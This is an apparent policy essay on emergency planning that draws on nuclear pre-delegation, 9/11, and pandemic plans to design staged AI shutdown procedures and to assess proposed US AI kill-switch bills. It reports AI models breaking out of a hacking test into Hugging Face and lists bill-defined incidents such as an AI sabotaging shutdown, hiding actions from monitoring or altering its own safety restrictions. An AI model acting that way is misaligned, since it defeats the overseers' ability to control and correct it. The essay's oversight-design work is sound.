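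The outages increased demands for an AI "kill switch" like the one in the pending federal bill, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Suppose officials had been able to order shutdowns on November 17. Mullin's 98% estimate implied a 2% chance of a cyberattack, and the chance that a developer's model had launched one on its own was presumably smaller. At those odds, shutting down every leading model would have been a bad decision, because it would have cut off hospitals and companies that rely on them and engineers using them to repair software.

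Officials could, however, reasonably have asked each developer to save its records and check within a day whether its models had connected to the affected organizations. This would have taken little effort, and an unexplained connection would have raised the probability enough to justify further action. Bill Gates argues that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off. But the two work well together, since good monitoring can help officials avoid an unnecessary shutdown or recognize when they need one.

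The FAA responded in stages. It first stopped departures, before it knew the cause, because controllers were receiving unreliable information, and airlines canceled more than 12,000 flights that day. This precaution was expensive but sensible, because planes could have collided. Engineers then found and blocked the two sites that were sending inconsistent data, and the network stabilized. The FAA let flights resume, disabled one function on about 60 new routers and halted further installations while it investigated.

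### The developer's stages

Staff at the hypothetical developer test their plan against the week of the outages and find that none of its triggers would have fired, because no test result had changed and nobody had reported a copy of the model. They don't want to suspend the model whenever a bank's website fails, so they add a first stage with a smaller response to weak evidence.

| Stage | When it starts | What the company does |
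|---|---|---|
| **1. Hold and check** | A serious emergency elsewhere has no known cause, and the model could have contributed | Save all records, search them for contact with the affected systems, and have a person approve each tool action outside the company's network |
| **2. Suspend** | The search finds contact that nobody can explain, records are missing, or an existing trigger requires suspension | Stop training, testing and tool use |
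| **3. Withdraw** | The company has tried to fix the cause and failed | Carry out Sequel 2, the permanent withdrawal |

The first stage ends after 24 hours unless someone gives a written reason to renew it. About 300 of the model's 2,000 daily tool tasks reach outside systems. Approving them at five minutes each takes 25 hours of staff time a day, which the company can manage for a few days. Strong evidence still leads directly to the second stage.

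Whoever starts a stage must also write down the estimated chance that the model is involved and what finding would raise or lower it. The estimate can be a range, but not "unknown". The company's lawyers, who have read about the vaccine manufacturers, check the customer contracts and find that the company has promised uninterrupted tool access. They start negotiating an exception for safety checks before anyone needs it.

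## Deciding who may start the plan

A trigger that calls for a decision does little good if the person authorized to make it is asleep, on a plane or dead. The US government worked on this problem throughout the Cold War, because a Soviet attack on Washington could have killed the president and most possible successors within minutes.

### Successors, bunkers and draft orders

The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 put the Speaker of the House next in line after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Even a clear list can fail in a crisis. When a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, Vice President Bush was on a plane with poor secure communications. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House and that he came directly after the vice president.

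Successors also needed somewhere to work. The government dug a bunker for civilian officials into Mount Weather, a ridge about 50 miles west of Washington, and another for the military at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. Congress had a secret shelter with beds for about 1,100 people under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia some 250 miles from Washington. By the time builders finished it in the early 1960s, a Soviet missile could reach Washington in about half an hour, so the shelter was useful only if Congress left well before an attack. The government kept it ready for three decades, until the journalist Ted Gup revealed it in the *Washington Post* in 1992.

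Eisenhower's staff also drafted orders, which officials call presidential emergency action documents, for a president to sign in an emergency. The government has never published one, but other official papers indicate that early drafts covered censorship, martial law and the detention of people it considered dangerous. In 1958 Eisenhower wrote to a small group of men, including the president of the broadcaster CBS, appointing each in advance to run an emergency agency. Ready-made orders save hours of drafting and legal review, but Congress and the courts can't object to them while they are secret.

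### Letting commanders fire without asking

None of this would help if an attack killed the president before anyone could find a successor. Eisenhower addressed this with pre-delegation, which means authorizing a subordinate in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. In May 1957 he approved an authorization for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons, and they had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. They could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The National Security Archive has published many of the documents.

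In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that under these arrangements a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. A broken telephone line at either end would be enough to cut him off.

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off when they don't, but measures that help with one goal often harm the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). In 1962, for example, Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made unauthorized use harder, but they also meant that someone had to deliver the codes in wartime.

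A small calculation shows the same trade-off for any emergency plan. Suppose three people could each start it. Each has an 80% chance of answering within half an hour, and a 1% chance per year of wanting to start it wrongly. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Who must agree | Chance of a decision in time | Chance of a wrongful start per year |
|---|---|---|
| One named person, with no deputy | 80% | 1% |
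| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Letting deputies act alone makes a decision much more likely, but it also leads to more mistakes. That tradeoff is good for suspending an AI model, which the company can undo, and terrible for launching missiles. But the chances of each person being unreachable or misled are rarely independent. One network failure can cut off all three people, and one convincing false report can mislead them all.

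Delegation also depends on what the subordinate may do. Until October 1968, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack. These instructions could have applied even to a conventional or accidental attack. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a limited response and treated the two countries separately. The earlier instructions had applied the single script of SIOP-62 when the president was absent, leaving nobody with clear authority to choose a smaller response.

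### September 11, 2001

The U.S. government first used its continuity plans in a real attack on September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) gives the fullest official account of how leaders communicated that morning. President Bush was visiting a school in Florida when the second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. Air Force One took off at about 9:54 with no fixed destination. Bush wanted to return to Washington, but his advisers and the Secret Service persuaded him to fly first to air bases in Louisiana and then Nebraska. He returned to the White House that evening.

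Secret Service agents had meanwhile hurried Vice President Cheney into the shelter under the White House. At 9:59, 56 minutes after the second plane hit, a White House military officer joined a Pentagon conference call and asked for continuity measures to begin. Helicopters took Speaker Dennis Hastert and other congressional leaders to Mount Weather.

Several people refused to follow the plan. Cheney declined to leave the White House for a more distant site because he would have lost contact on the way. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld stayed at the burning Pentagon and sent his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, to Raven Rock. Robert Byrd, the president pro tempore, went home. Cheney and Rumsfeld had good reasons to stay, since moving would have interrupted their work. But as a result of all three decisions, three of the people the plan was meant to protect remained in or near the city under attack.

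Communications were worse than the planners had expected. Bush's line to the White House shelter kept cutting out. The Pentagon had trouble connecting the FAA to its conference call, and the FAA official who finally joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions. Rumsfeld spent part of the crucial hour helping at the crash site and didn't join the Pentagon's command center until shortly before 10:30.

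The most important decision on the morning of September 11, 2001, was whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Under the rules at the time, only the president or the defense secretary could order it. Between 10:10 and 10:15, an aide told Vice President Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away, and Cheney authorized fighters to engage it. Bush and Cheney said that Bush had approved this in an earlier call. The 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records are incomplete. Another aide suggested that Cheney check with Bush, who confirmed the order by 10:20.

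United Flight 93, the plane that leaders in Washington had in mind, had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers. The shootdown order reached the regional air defense headquarters at 10:31, but commanders there didn't pass it to the pilots because they weren't sure how pilots should carry it out. Leaders in Washington believed the fighters overhead could shoot, but those pilots had orders only to identify aircraft.

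Other fighters did have permission. The Secret Service had asked an Air National Guard unit outside Washington for help, and the unit's general let his pilots decide for themselves whether to fire. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they hadn't known about those planes. For part of the morning, two groups of armed pilots flew over the capital under different rules, and the less restrictive rules had come through an improvised channel. Cheney decided within minutes of hearing about the plane, so the problem went well beyond finding someone to decide. The order also had to reach the people who would carry it out, by a reliable route and in words they could act on.

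### What changed after the attacks

Within weeks the Pentagon authorized two Air Force generals to order an airliner shot down as a last resort, if there was no time to reach the president or other senior leaders. This was another case of pre-delegation, but for a narrower act. The government also began rotating about 100 senior civilian officials through secret sites outside Washington, so that some successors would already be in place. The *Washington Post* revealed the rotation in March 2002, and several leaders of Congress said nobody had told them about it.

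President Bush issued a new national continuity policy in 2007, and President Obama replaced it with Presidential Policy Directive 40 in 2016. The public rules for carrying out the directive, from January 2017, require federal agencies to resume their most important functions within 12 hours and sustain them for up to 30 days. Each agency needs an order of succession at least three positions deep, preferably with people in different places. It also needs written delegations of authority that specify when they take effect, what they allow and when they end. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all national continuity policies, so the details may change.

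These requirements would suit an AI company well. They cover succession and delegation separately, which matters because a deputy filling in for the boss may still lack the authority to shut anything down.

### Who would hold the switch for AI

The US Congress has two main proposals for an AI "kill switch", and they differ on who would decide whether to use it. The bipartisan *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the House of Representatives, would give that decision to the secretary of homeland security. The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

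Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system or cut off its users, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of these counts as one:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
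- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

If the secretary determines, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, which the company would have to carry out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained that officials would get no direct access to the company's servers.

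The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company earning $100 million a day might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more.

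### The breach the bill may miss

The bill's sponsors, Lieu and Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not apply to such an incident. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test of hacking ability. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, but one of the models involved was unreleased.

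A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the models left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a $20 million daily fine would certainly dispute that the test had ended. The bill would let officials revise which companies and systems it covers, so they might be able to close the second gap by regulation. It gives them no similar power over the definition of an incident.

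The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models to misbehave, and companies would test less if any misbehavior they provoked could lead to an emergency order. A better exclusion would cover only behavior that stays inside the test environment. Models that anyone can download would need a different solution, because their developers can't switch off other people's copies. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect these models, according to an article on his office's website.

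### Leaving the decision to the company

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism, but the developer would decide when to use it. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. A company can usually see a problem first and knows its own systems best, but it also loses money during a shutdown. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a company's leaders overrule their safety team because they fear a competitor, which shows why some lawmakers want someone besides the company to be able to order a shutdown too.

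On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. His bill can still pass by an ordinary vote.

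The House bill was in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, after which he or someone else would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position in the next Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats have elected him caucus chair. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the decision to the commerce secretary if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Unlike the Kill Switch Act's emergency power, that wording would let the government act before an incident.

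### Keeping emergency powers temporary

A power to shut down AI systems could outlast the emergency that justified it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can normally end it only with enough votes to override a veto. Presidents have kept the emergency over the 1979 Iran hostage crisis in force for more than forty years.

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for settling the limits on AI emergency powers before anyone uses them. Its article is mainly about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster so broadly that "man-made" events qualify, and then let the governor suspend regulations or seize private property. Cato wants three limits:

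- **A narrow trigger.** A governor should need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unchecked warning should not be enough.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration should lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless lawmakers ratify it.
- **Limits on length and scope.** Each renewal should need fresh evidence and a new vote, and the law should list which powers apply to AI.

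The COVID-19 pandemic provides some support for setting limits on emergency powers early. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, when the debate over them had already become partisan.

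The Kill Switch Act has some protections, including a duty to report each order to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. But the order would have no expiry date, so the company would have to challenge it to end it. Under Cato's approach, the government would have to justify continuing it.

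### When consultation takes too long

The opposite complaint is that even modest checks take too long when software can act in seconds. The Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for consulting the other two officials. Suppose an AI system is breaking into computers, and the number it controls doubles every 20 minutes. If the secretary needs 40 minutes to find and brief each official in turn, the system will control 16 times as many computers by the end. A single 40-minute joint call would cut that to four times as many. The 15-day reporting period could matter far more, because the secretary can't consult anyone about an unreported incident.

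Cato replies that its limits don't prevent a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of the vote and the expiry date, which come later. The argument is less convincing for the trigger, because an independent body may need days to examine a system that only its developer understands. In those first hours, the developer's own warning may be the best evidence available.

One solution is to require more checks for longer orders. Acting alone, the secretary could impose a 24-hour suspension after a credible warning from the company or anyone else. Extending it to 14 days would require consultation and an independent finding, and anything longer would require a vote in Congress. A mistaken official could still do serious damage in 24 hours, so even the first order should be as narrow as the available controls allow.

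### The developer's deciders

The invented developer's staff had assumed that the chief executive would make every decision, but her calendar shows that she spends about six hours a week on planes with unreliable internet. So they give the decision to suspend to the head of safety and name two deputies who may act alone.

| Decision | Who makes it | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start Stage 1, hold and check | The engineer on duty | The engineer on duty at the second office decides |
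| Declare a security alert false | The engineer and the security analyst on duty, together | The full suspension starts after 30 minutes |
| Start the full suspension after a disputed test or a written warning | The head of safety, then the head of security, then the head of operations | The full suspension starts at the 24-hour deadline |
| Start the full suspension in an emergency that no trigger covers | The same three people, with ten minutes to reach each | The engineer on duty may start it after 30 minutes |
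| Continue a suspension beyond 72 hours | The chief executive, the head of safety and an outside board member, by majority | The suspension continues, and the full board meets within a day |
| Withdraw the model permanently | The full board | The suspension continues |

The engineer's power to suspend is delegated in advance, so the staff write down its limits. The engineer may carry out the full suspension but may not delete anything. An engineer who uses this power in good faith can't be punished for a false alarm.

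The staff argue about the 72-hour limit. A government order should lapse unless someone renews it, because the main worry is that officials will keep a power they no longer need. If the company's suspension lapsed in the same way, a dangerous model could restart because three people missed a meeting. The staff therefore let the head of safety's sole authority expire after 72 hours but leave the suspension in place. The board should still have a strong reason to meet, since the company loses revenue during the suspension.

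The orders need fixed wording too. "Suspend now" means the full suspension, and the engineer must repeat the order and confirm when the tools are off. After adding everyone's name and home telephone number to the list, the staff find that the head of safety and her first deputy are booked on the same flight to a conference, so both could be unreachable at once.

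## Keeping an owner through reorganizations and changes of administration

A list of people who can start a plan goes out of date whenever one of them changes jobs, so the plan needs an owner, a named office or person responsible for keeping it current, known, funded and exercised. When COVID-19 arrived, the United States had a pandemic plan that fit the disease quite well. But a reorganization two years earlier had dissolved the White House team that looked after it, and officials made little use of the plan.

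### A playbook written after Ebola

The plan grew out of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed about 11,000 people. J. Stephen Morrison's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018) describes the American response in 2014 as ad hoc and chaotic. The Obama administration took months to recognize how badly WHO was failing. It didn't appoint Ron Klain to coordinate its own response until October, after a patient in Dallas had infected two nurses. The White House also set up a small directorate for global health security and biodefense on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president. Accounts date the directorate's creation anywhere from 2014 to 2016.

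In 2016 the NSC staff finished the 69-page *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. For each phase of an outbreak, it lists questions, the agencies that should answer them, and the decisions that depend on the answers, but it gives few orders. Once a threat is credible, for example, the health department has to report whether testing is keeping up with the number of cases, and senior officials have to find money for the response and consider declaring a public health emergency.

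The playbook was written for leaders who would have to act on incomplete information. It put coronaviruses in the same tier of respiratory threats as new kinds of influenza and listed "novel coronaviruses" as a cause for heightened concern, so it avoided the British mistake of expecting only influenza to cause a large outbreak.

The playbook has separate phases for outbreaks abroad and at home. The table shows the domestic triggers and when COVID-19 met them.

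| Phase | Trigger | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere, of a disease that could cause a pandemic | By January 9, 2020 |
| Credible threat | Several confirmed human cases anywhere | By January 12 |
| First response phase | Sustained spread between people anywhere, or a US public health emergency | By January 31 |
| Second response phase | US cases exceed a state's resources, or a state asks for help | Early March |
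| Third response phase | Cases keep climbing and disrupt essential services, or the president declares a disaster or emergency | By March 13 |

### The plan loses its readers

Four former officials told Politico that the Trump administration was briefed on the playbook in 2017, according to The Dispatch's *Did the Obama Administration Leave Behind Any Kind of Pandemic Plan?* Two of Politico's sources recalled that Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about it. But John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and quickly forced Bossert out. A month later, the White House dismissed Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who ran the directorate, and abolished his post, one day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak.

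Officials in the directorate had been responsible for the playbook. One former official said that after the reorganization it went on a shelf and many people forgot about it.

In March 2020 two former NSC officials disagreed in the *Washington Post* about what the reorganization had removed. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued that closing it had contributed to the government's "sluggish domestic response", according to a summary by NTI, the nonprofit where she then worked. Tim Morrison (2020), in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, replied that Bolton had merged it with two others, which dealt with arms control and with terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. Morrison had led the merged directorate for a year and thought that combining related experts made it stronger. His biodefense staff had written a national strategy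 and coordinated the US response to Ebola in the Congo.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Stephen Morrison, who strongly opposed the change, also reported in June 2018 that Ziemer's team was still in the White House. The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office* reports Tim Morrison's claim that no staff member lost a position, but this seems to be true only of the people below Ziemer. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* reports that some of them went to a unit for international organizations, so the merger also split the team.

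The main loss was a senior official who worked only on health threats. Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* argues that the remaining staff ended up in directorates with other priorities. The White House countered that the experts now had a single, more senior boss instead of two. That could have given them more influence, but a boss who also handles nuclear proliferation has less time for pandemics. Outside the Beltway's *NSC Pandemic Office Wasn't Shuttered, Just Consolidated* similarly argues that a merged office may neglect pandemics for more glamorous military subjects.

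Neither article establishes who was responsible for the playbook after May 2018. Tim Morrison lists a strategy, a presidential memorandum and an order on influenza vaccines among his team's achievements, but doesn't mention updating or rehearsing the playbook. An office can keep nearly all its experts and still lose track of a plan if nobody reassigns responsibility for it.

### Ignored or replaced

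Former Obama officials said the Trump administration ignored the playbook in 2020, but Klain said in Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'* that he didn't know whether Trump's team had read it. The NSC had marked the playbook "Not for Public Distribution", so few outsiders could have asked about it. In May 2020 Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, claimed Obama had left no pandemic plan. He withdrew the claim within days, according to KFF Health News' *Evidence Shows Obama Team Left A Pandemic 'Game Plan' For Trump Administration*.

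The administration argued that the playbook was dated, that the government had never formally adopted it, and that newer plans guided the response. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Kayleigh McEnany*, McEnany called it a "thin packet of paper" and held up two thick binders. One contained the 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan, and the other a January 2020 report on Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise.

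Some of this is fair, since officials did use the crisis action plan and issued a version adapted to COVID-19 on March 13. But a report on an exercise is not a response plan, and the NSC staff had written the playbook to complement an earlier version of the crisis action plan. The playbook set out what the White House should decide and when, so a newer plan for the agencies didn't make it redundant. When reporters asked whether the new documents called for more protective equipment at the start of a pandemic, McEnany mostly listed what the government had since delivered.

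Following the playbook would probably have helped most with protective equipment. One of its early questions is whether health workers have enough. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) reported in late March that the government should have started gathering masks and gloves at least two months earlier, based on the playbook's recommendations. An Associated Press review of federal contracts found that agencies mostly waited until mid-March to place bulk orders. The government had delivered more than 90 million N95 masks by mid-May, so an earlier start might have gotten some of them to hospitals before the first peak in April.

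Following the playbook might also have sped up funding and testing. It recommended deciding early whether to ask Congress for extra funds, but the administration didn't ask until February 24, about six weeks after the threat became credible. The CDC sent out faulty test kits in early February, and most other laboratories couldn't use their own tests until the end of the month. Regular questions about testing could have brought the delay to senior officials' attention sooner, though they wouldn't have fixed the kits.

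This account relies partly on hindsight. Officials could have gone through every question in January and still decided to wait. They also couldn't release masks they didn't have, because neither administration had properly refilled the national stockpile after the 2009 pandemic. Outside the Beltway reasonably objects that coordination achieves little if the president doesn't trust the process. The playbook could plausibly have given the country several extra weeks to prepare, but it is much less plausible that it would have changed Trump's view of the virus.

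### The office stays but the work stops

Canada's outbreak-warning team stopped sending alerts even though nobody closed it. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), part of the Public Health Agency of Canada, searches news from around the world for signs of outbreaks, and it noticed early reports of SARS in China in 2002. Its analysts sent alerts to health officials in Canada and abroad, including WHO, until managers began to require approval from higher up. The alerts stopped in May 2019 and didn't resume until August 2020, after the *Globe and Mail* had reported the gap.

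An independent review in 2021 found confusion about what the alerts were for and who should approve them. But it also found that GPHIN had noticed the Wuhan outbreak around December 31, 2019, and promptly told senior Canadian officials. WHO learned of the outbreak at about the same time, so the missing alert may have made little difference to Canada. Other countries had more reason to complain, since they would have received an alert too.

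In the United Kingdom, the pandemic plan still had owners, but they were occupied with other work. In 2018 and 2019 the government was preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The National Audit Office (2021) found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated emergency planning, had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time staff to these preparations. A board meant to improve readiness for pandemic influenza stopped meeting for about a year.

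Preparing for a disorderly Brexit was sensible contingency planning. Hancock told the Covid-19 Inquiry that this work taught officials a great deal about how medicines reached the country, which helped them avoid running out of intensive care drugs in 2020. But knowing where drugs come from is no substitute for a system of mass testing, so this benefit doesn't show that the pandemic work could safely wait. An owner needs some staff whom managers can't reassign to the latest crisis unless someone senior accepts the risk.

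### Making ownership last

A plan can lose its owner when a government abolishes the office responsible for it, merges that office with another, or lets the people who know the plan leave. A newer plan can also replace it without covering everything it did, and new leaders may dislike it because they associate it with their predecessor. Stephen Morrison read the 2018 reorganization partly as a slap at Obama's legacy. But partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because Obama had closed an earlier White House health security office in 2009, according to The Daily Signal.

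The pandemic influenza plan that President George W. Bush's administration wrote in 2005 survived these changes much better. Officials updated it in 2006 and 2009, began another update under Obama in 2016, and published that one under Trump in June 2017. The plan was public and belonged to the health department, where career staff remain when the president changes, whereas the playbook belonged to White House staff, whom every president can reorganize. Career staff are therefore usually better at keeping a plan current, but they have less access to the president and can lose authority inside their own agency, as GPHIN's analysts did.

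President Biden asked Cameron to rebuild the NSC directorate in 2021, and Congress went further in December 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law. A president can't abolish an office that exists by law, but he can leave it nearly empty. The office had 15 employees in 2024 and only two in 2026 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, 2026). Congress could require a minimum staff or a yearly public report, but it would still have to react if the White House ignored the requirement.

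A handover exercise helps when many people leave at once. A week before Trump's first inauguration, outgoing and incoming officials talked through several emergencies together, including a pandemic. But Politico found that about two-thirds of the Trump officials who took part had left the administration by March 2020. That amounts to roughly 30% a year. Suppose three people know a plan, and each has a 30% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all three are gone after three years is:

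(1 − 0.7³)³ ≈ 28%

If someone trains replacements at the end of each year for everyone who has left, the chance of losing all three in a single year at some point in the same period falls to about 8%. The real risk is higher, because people often leave around the same time, as Bossert and Ziemer did.

A review date protects against the kind of slow neglect that left the British influenza strategy out of date. But people often miss review dates, and a busy official can renew an old plan without reading it. The date works better if missing it has an inconvenient consequence. The review is also a good time to deal with rival plans, by recording which older document each new plan replaces and who takes over any duties the new plan leaves out.

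### Who owns the plans for AI

The US government's main office for testing advanced AI has already changed its name and mission. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in November 2023. Its first director left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules.

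However, the institute kept its role of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The new name may have protected this work by letting the Trump administration support an office it might otherwise have closed. As with the NSC merger, the useful question is which duties survived. A company that had planned to call the institute in an emergency would need to check whether the same people still answered and what they could now do.

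AI developers reorganize often too. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. Former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received that share. OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of the research, but he moved to Anthropic in August. In October 2024 the company also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for highly capable AI, and in February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team.

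OpenAI said it moved staff and work to other teams, and Tim Morrison said much the same about the NSC. OpenAI may have moved the research, but a promise of computing power is harder to transfer because a new team has little reason to insist on what its predecessor was promised. A developer can also keep its safety staff but change a promise, as Anthropic did when it revised its commitment to pause.

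The newest government owner is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump set up in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which makes its report due by February 12, 2027. One of its vice chairs, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

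The task force has advantages that the pandemic playbook lost, including senior leaders, a deadline and access to the president. But Clayton and his three vice chairs have other demanding jobs. Clayton is also the second adviser Trump has named to oversee AI, according to The News International's *Trump names Jay Clayton to lead new White House 'Super Intelligence' task force*. Representative Lori Trahan complained in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

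She is right that a president can end the task force at any time, though the pandemic office shows that a law alone would not guarantee much. For the next few months, a temporary group of powerful officials may well achieve more than a permanent office with two employees. The greater risk comes after the report, when companies will still need to know who receives their warnings and who acts on them. The task force should name a department to take over the reporting system, with staff and a budget, while its leaders still have the president's attention.

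### The developer's plan owner

A few interested staff have been working on the invented developer's plan in their spare time. They ask the chief executive for a full-time owner. She first offers the job to the head of safety, who says she already has to decide on suspensions and has no time to check telephone numbers. They agree to create a new post in the operations department, with a deputy in security so that reorganizing one department won't remove both people.

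| Duty | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| **Keep it current** | The owner checks every name, number and technical control monthly, and reviews the whole plan every six months and before each new flagship model |
| **Keep it known** | Anyone who joins the duty roster walks through the plan with the owner in the first week |
| **Keep it funded** | The plan has its own budget, which only the board can cut |
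| **Keep it exercised** | The owner schedules the drills and tracks the repairs they lead to |
| **Hand it over** | The old and new owners go through the plan together, call everyone on the list, and sign a record of unfinished work |
| **Survive a reorganization** | Nobody may abolish or merge the post until the board has named a new owner |
| **Notice neglect** | If a review is more than 30 days late, the company can't release a new model until someone completes it |

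The last line causes the most trouble. The sales team objects that a missed meeting could delay a release worth millions of dollars. The staff reply that a review takes two days, so the company can easily avoid the delay. The chief executive accepts the rule but lets the board grant one two-week extension if it gives its reasons in writing.

The new owner starts by putting the head of safety and her deputy on different flights. The record of unfinished work already has four entries: the separate system for sorting alerts, the isolated test machine, the customer contracts, and the agreements with cloud companies about finding a stolen copy. While calling everyone on the list, the owner adds a fifth, because the government contact left the US AI Safety Institute before it changed its name.

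## Building the capability the plan assumes

A plan can fit the emergency, have an owner and start on time, and still fail because nobody has the equipment it calls for. The United States had this problem in 2020 with its Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies for emergencies that exhaust what states and hospitals hold. Between March 11 and 24, the Stockpile's staff shipped 90% of their supplies that were useful against COVID-19, including about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million other face masks. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that the staff had distributed the supplies effectively but had far too few.

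That month, federal officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year (The Fiscal Times, *Number of the Day*, 2020). At that rate, about 9.6 million a day, 12 million masks would have lasted about 30 hours.

### Why the masks ran out

In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95 masks, according to Bloomberg News figures quoted by The Daily Wire. The Stockpile's managers gave out about three-quarters of their supply during the 2009 flu pandemic and never rebuilt it. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force and a trade association for safety equipment both recommended replacing the 100 million masks used. This was good advice, even though the association's members stood to profit.

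The Stockpile's managers had only about $600 million a year, and they prioritized drugs that ordinary suppliers don't sell. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that the health department spent nearly $5 billion of its regular funding on the Stockpile from 2015 to 2021, mostly to prepare for anthrax and smallpox. The government's expert group on medical supplies had advised against buying masks, because the Stockpile could normally get them on the open market.

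That is sensible advice for a local disaster, but in a pandemic every hospital, state and country wants masks at once. American hospitals held few because they relied on frequent small deliveries, and many of the factories were in China, where the outbreak began. Some hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores and beauty salons. Planners needed to ask whether masks would still be for sale during a pandemic, and a federal exercise in 2019 had already indicated that they wouldn't be.

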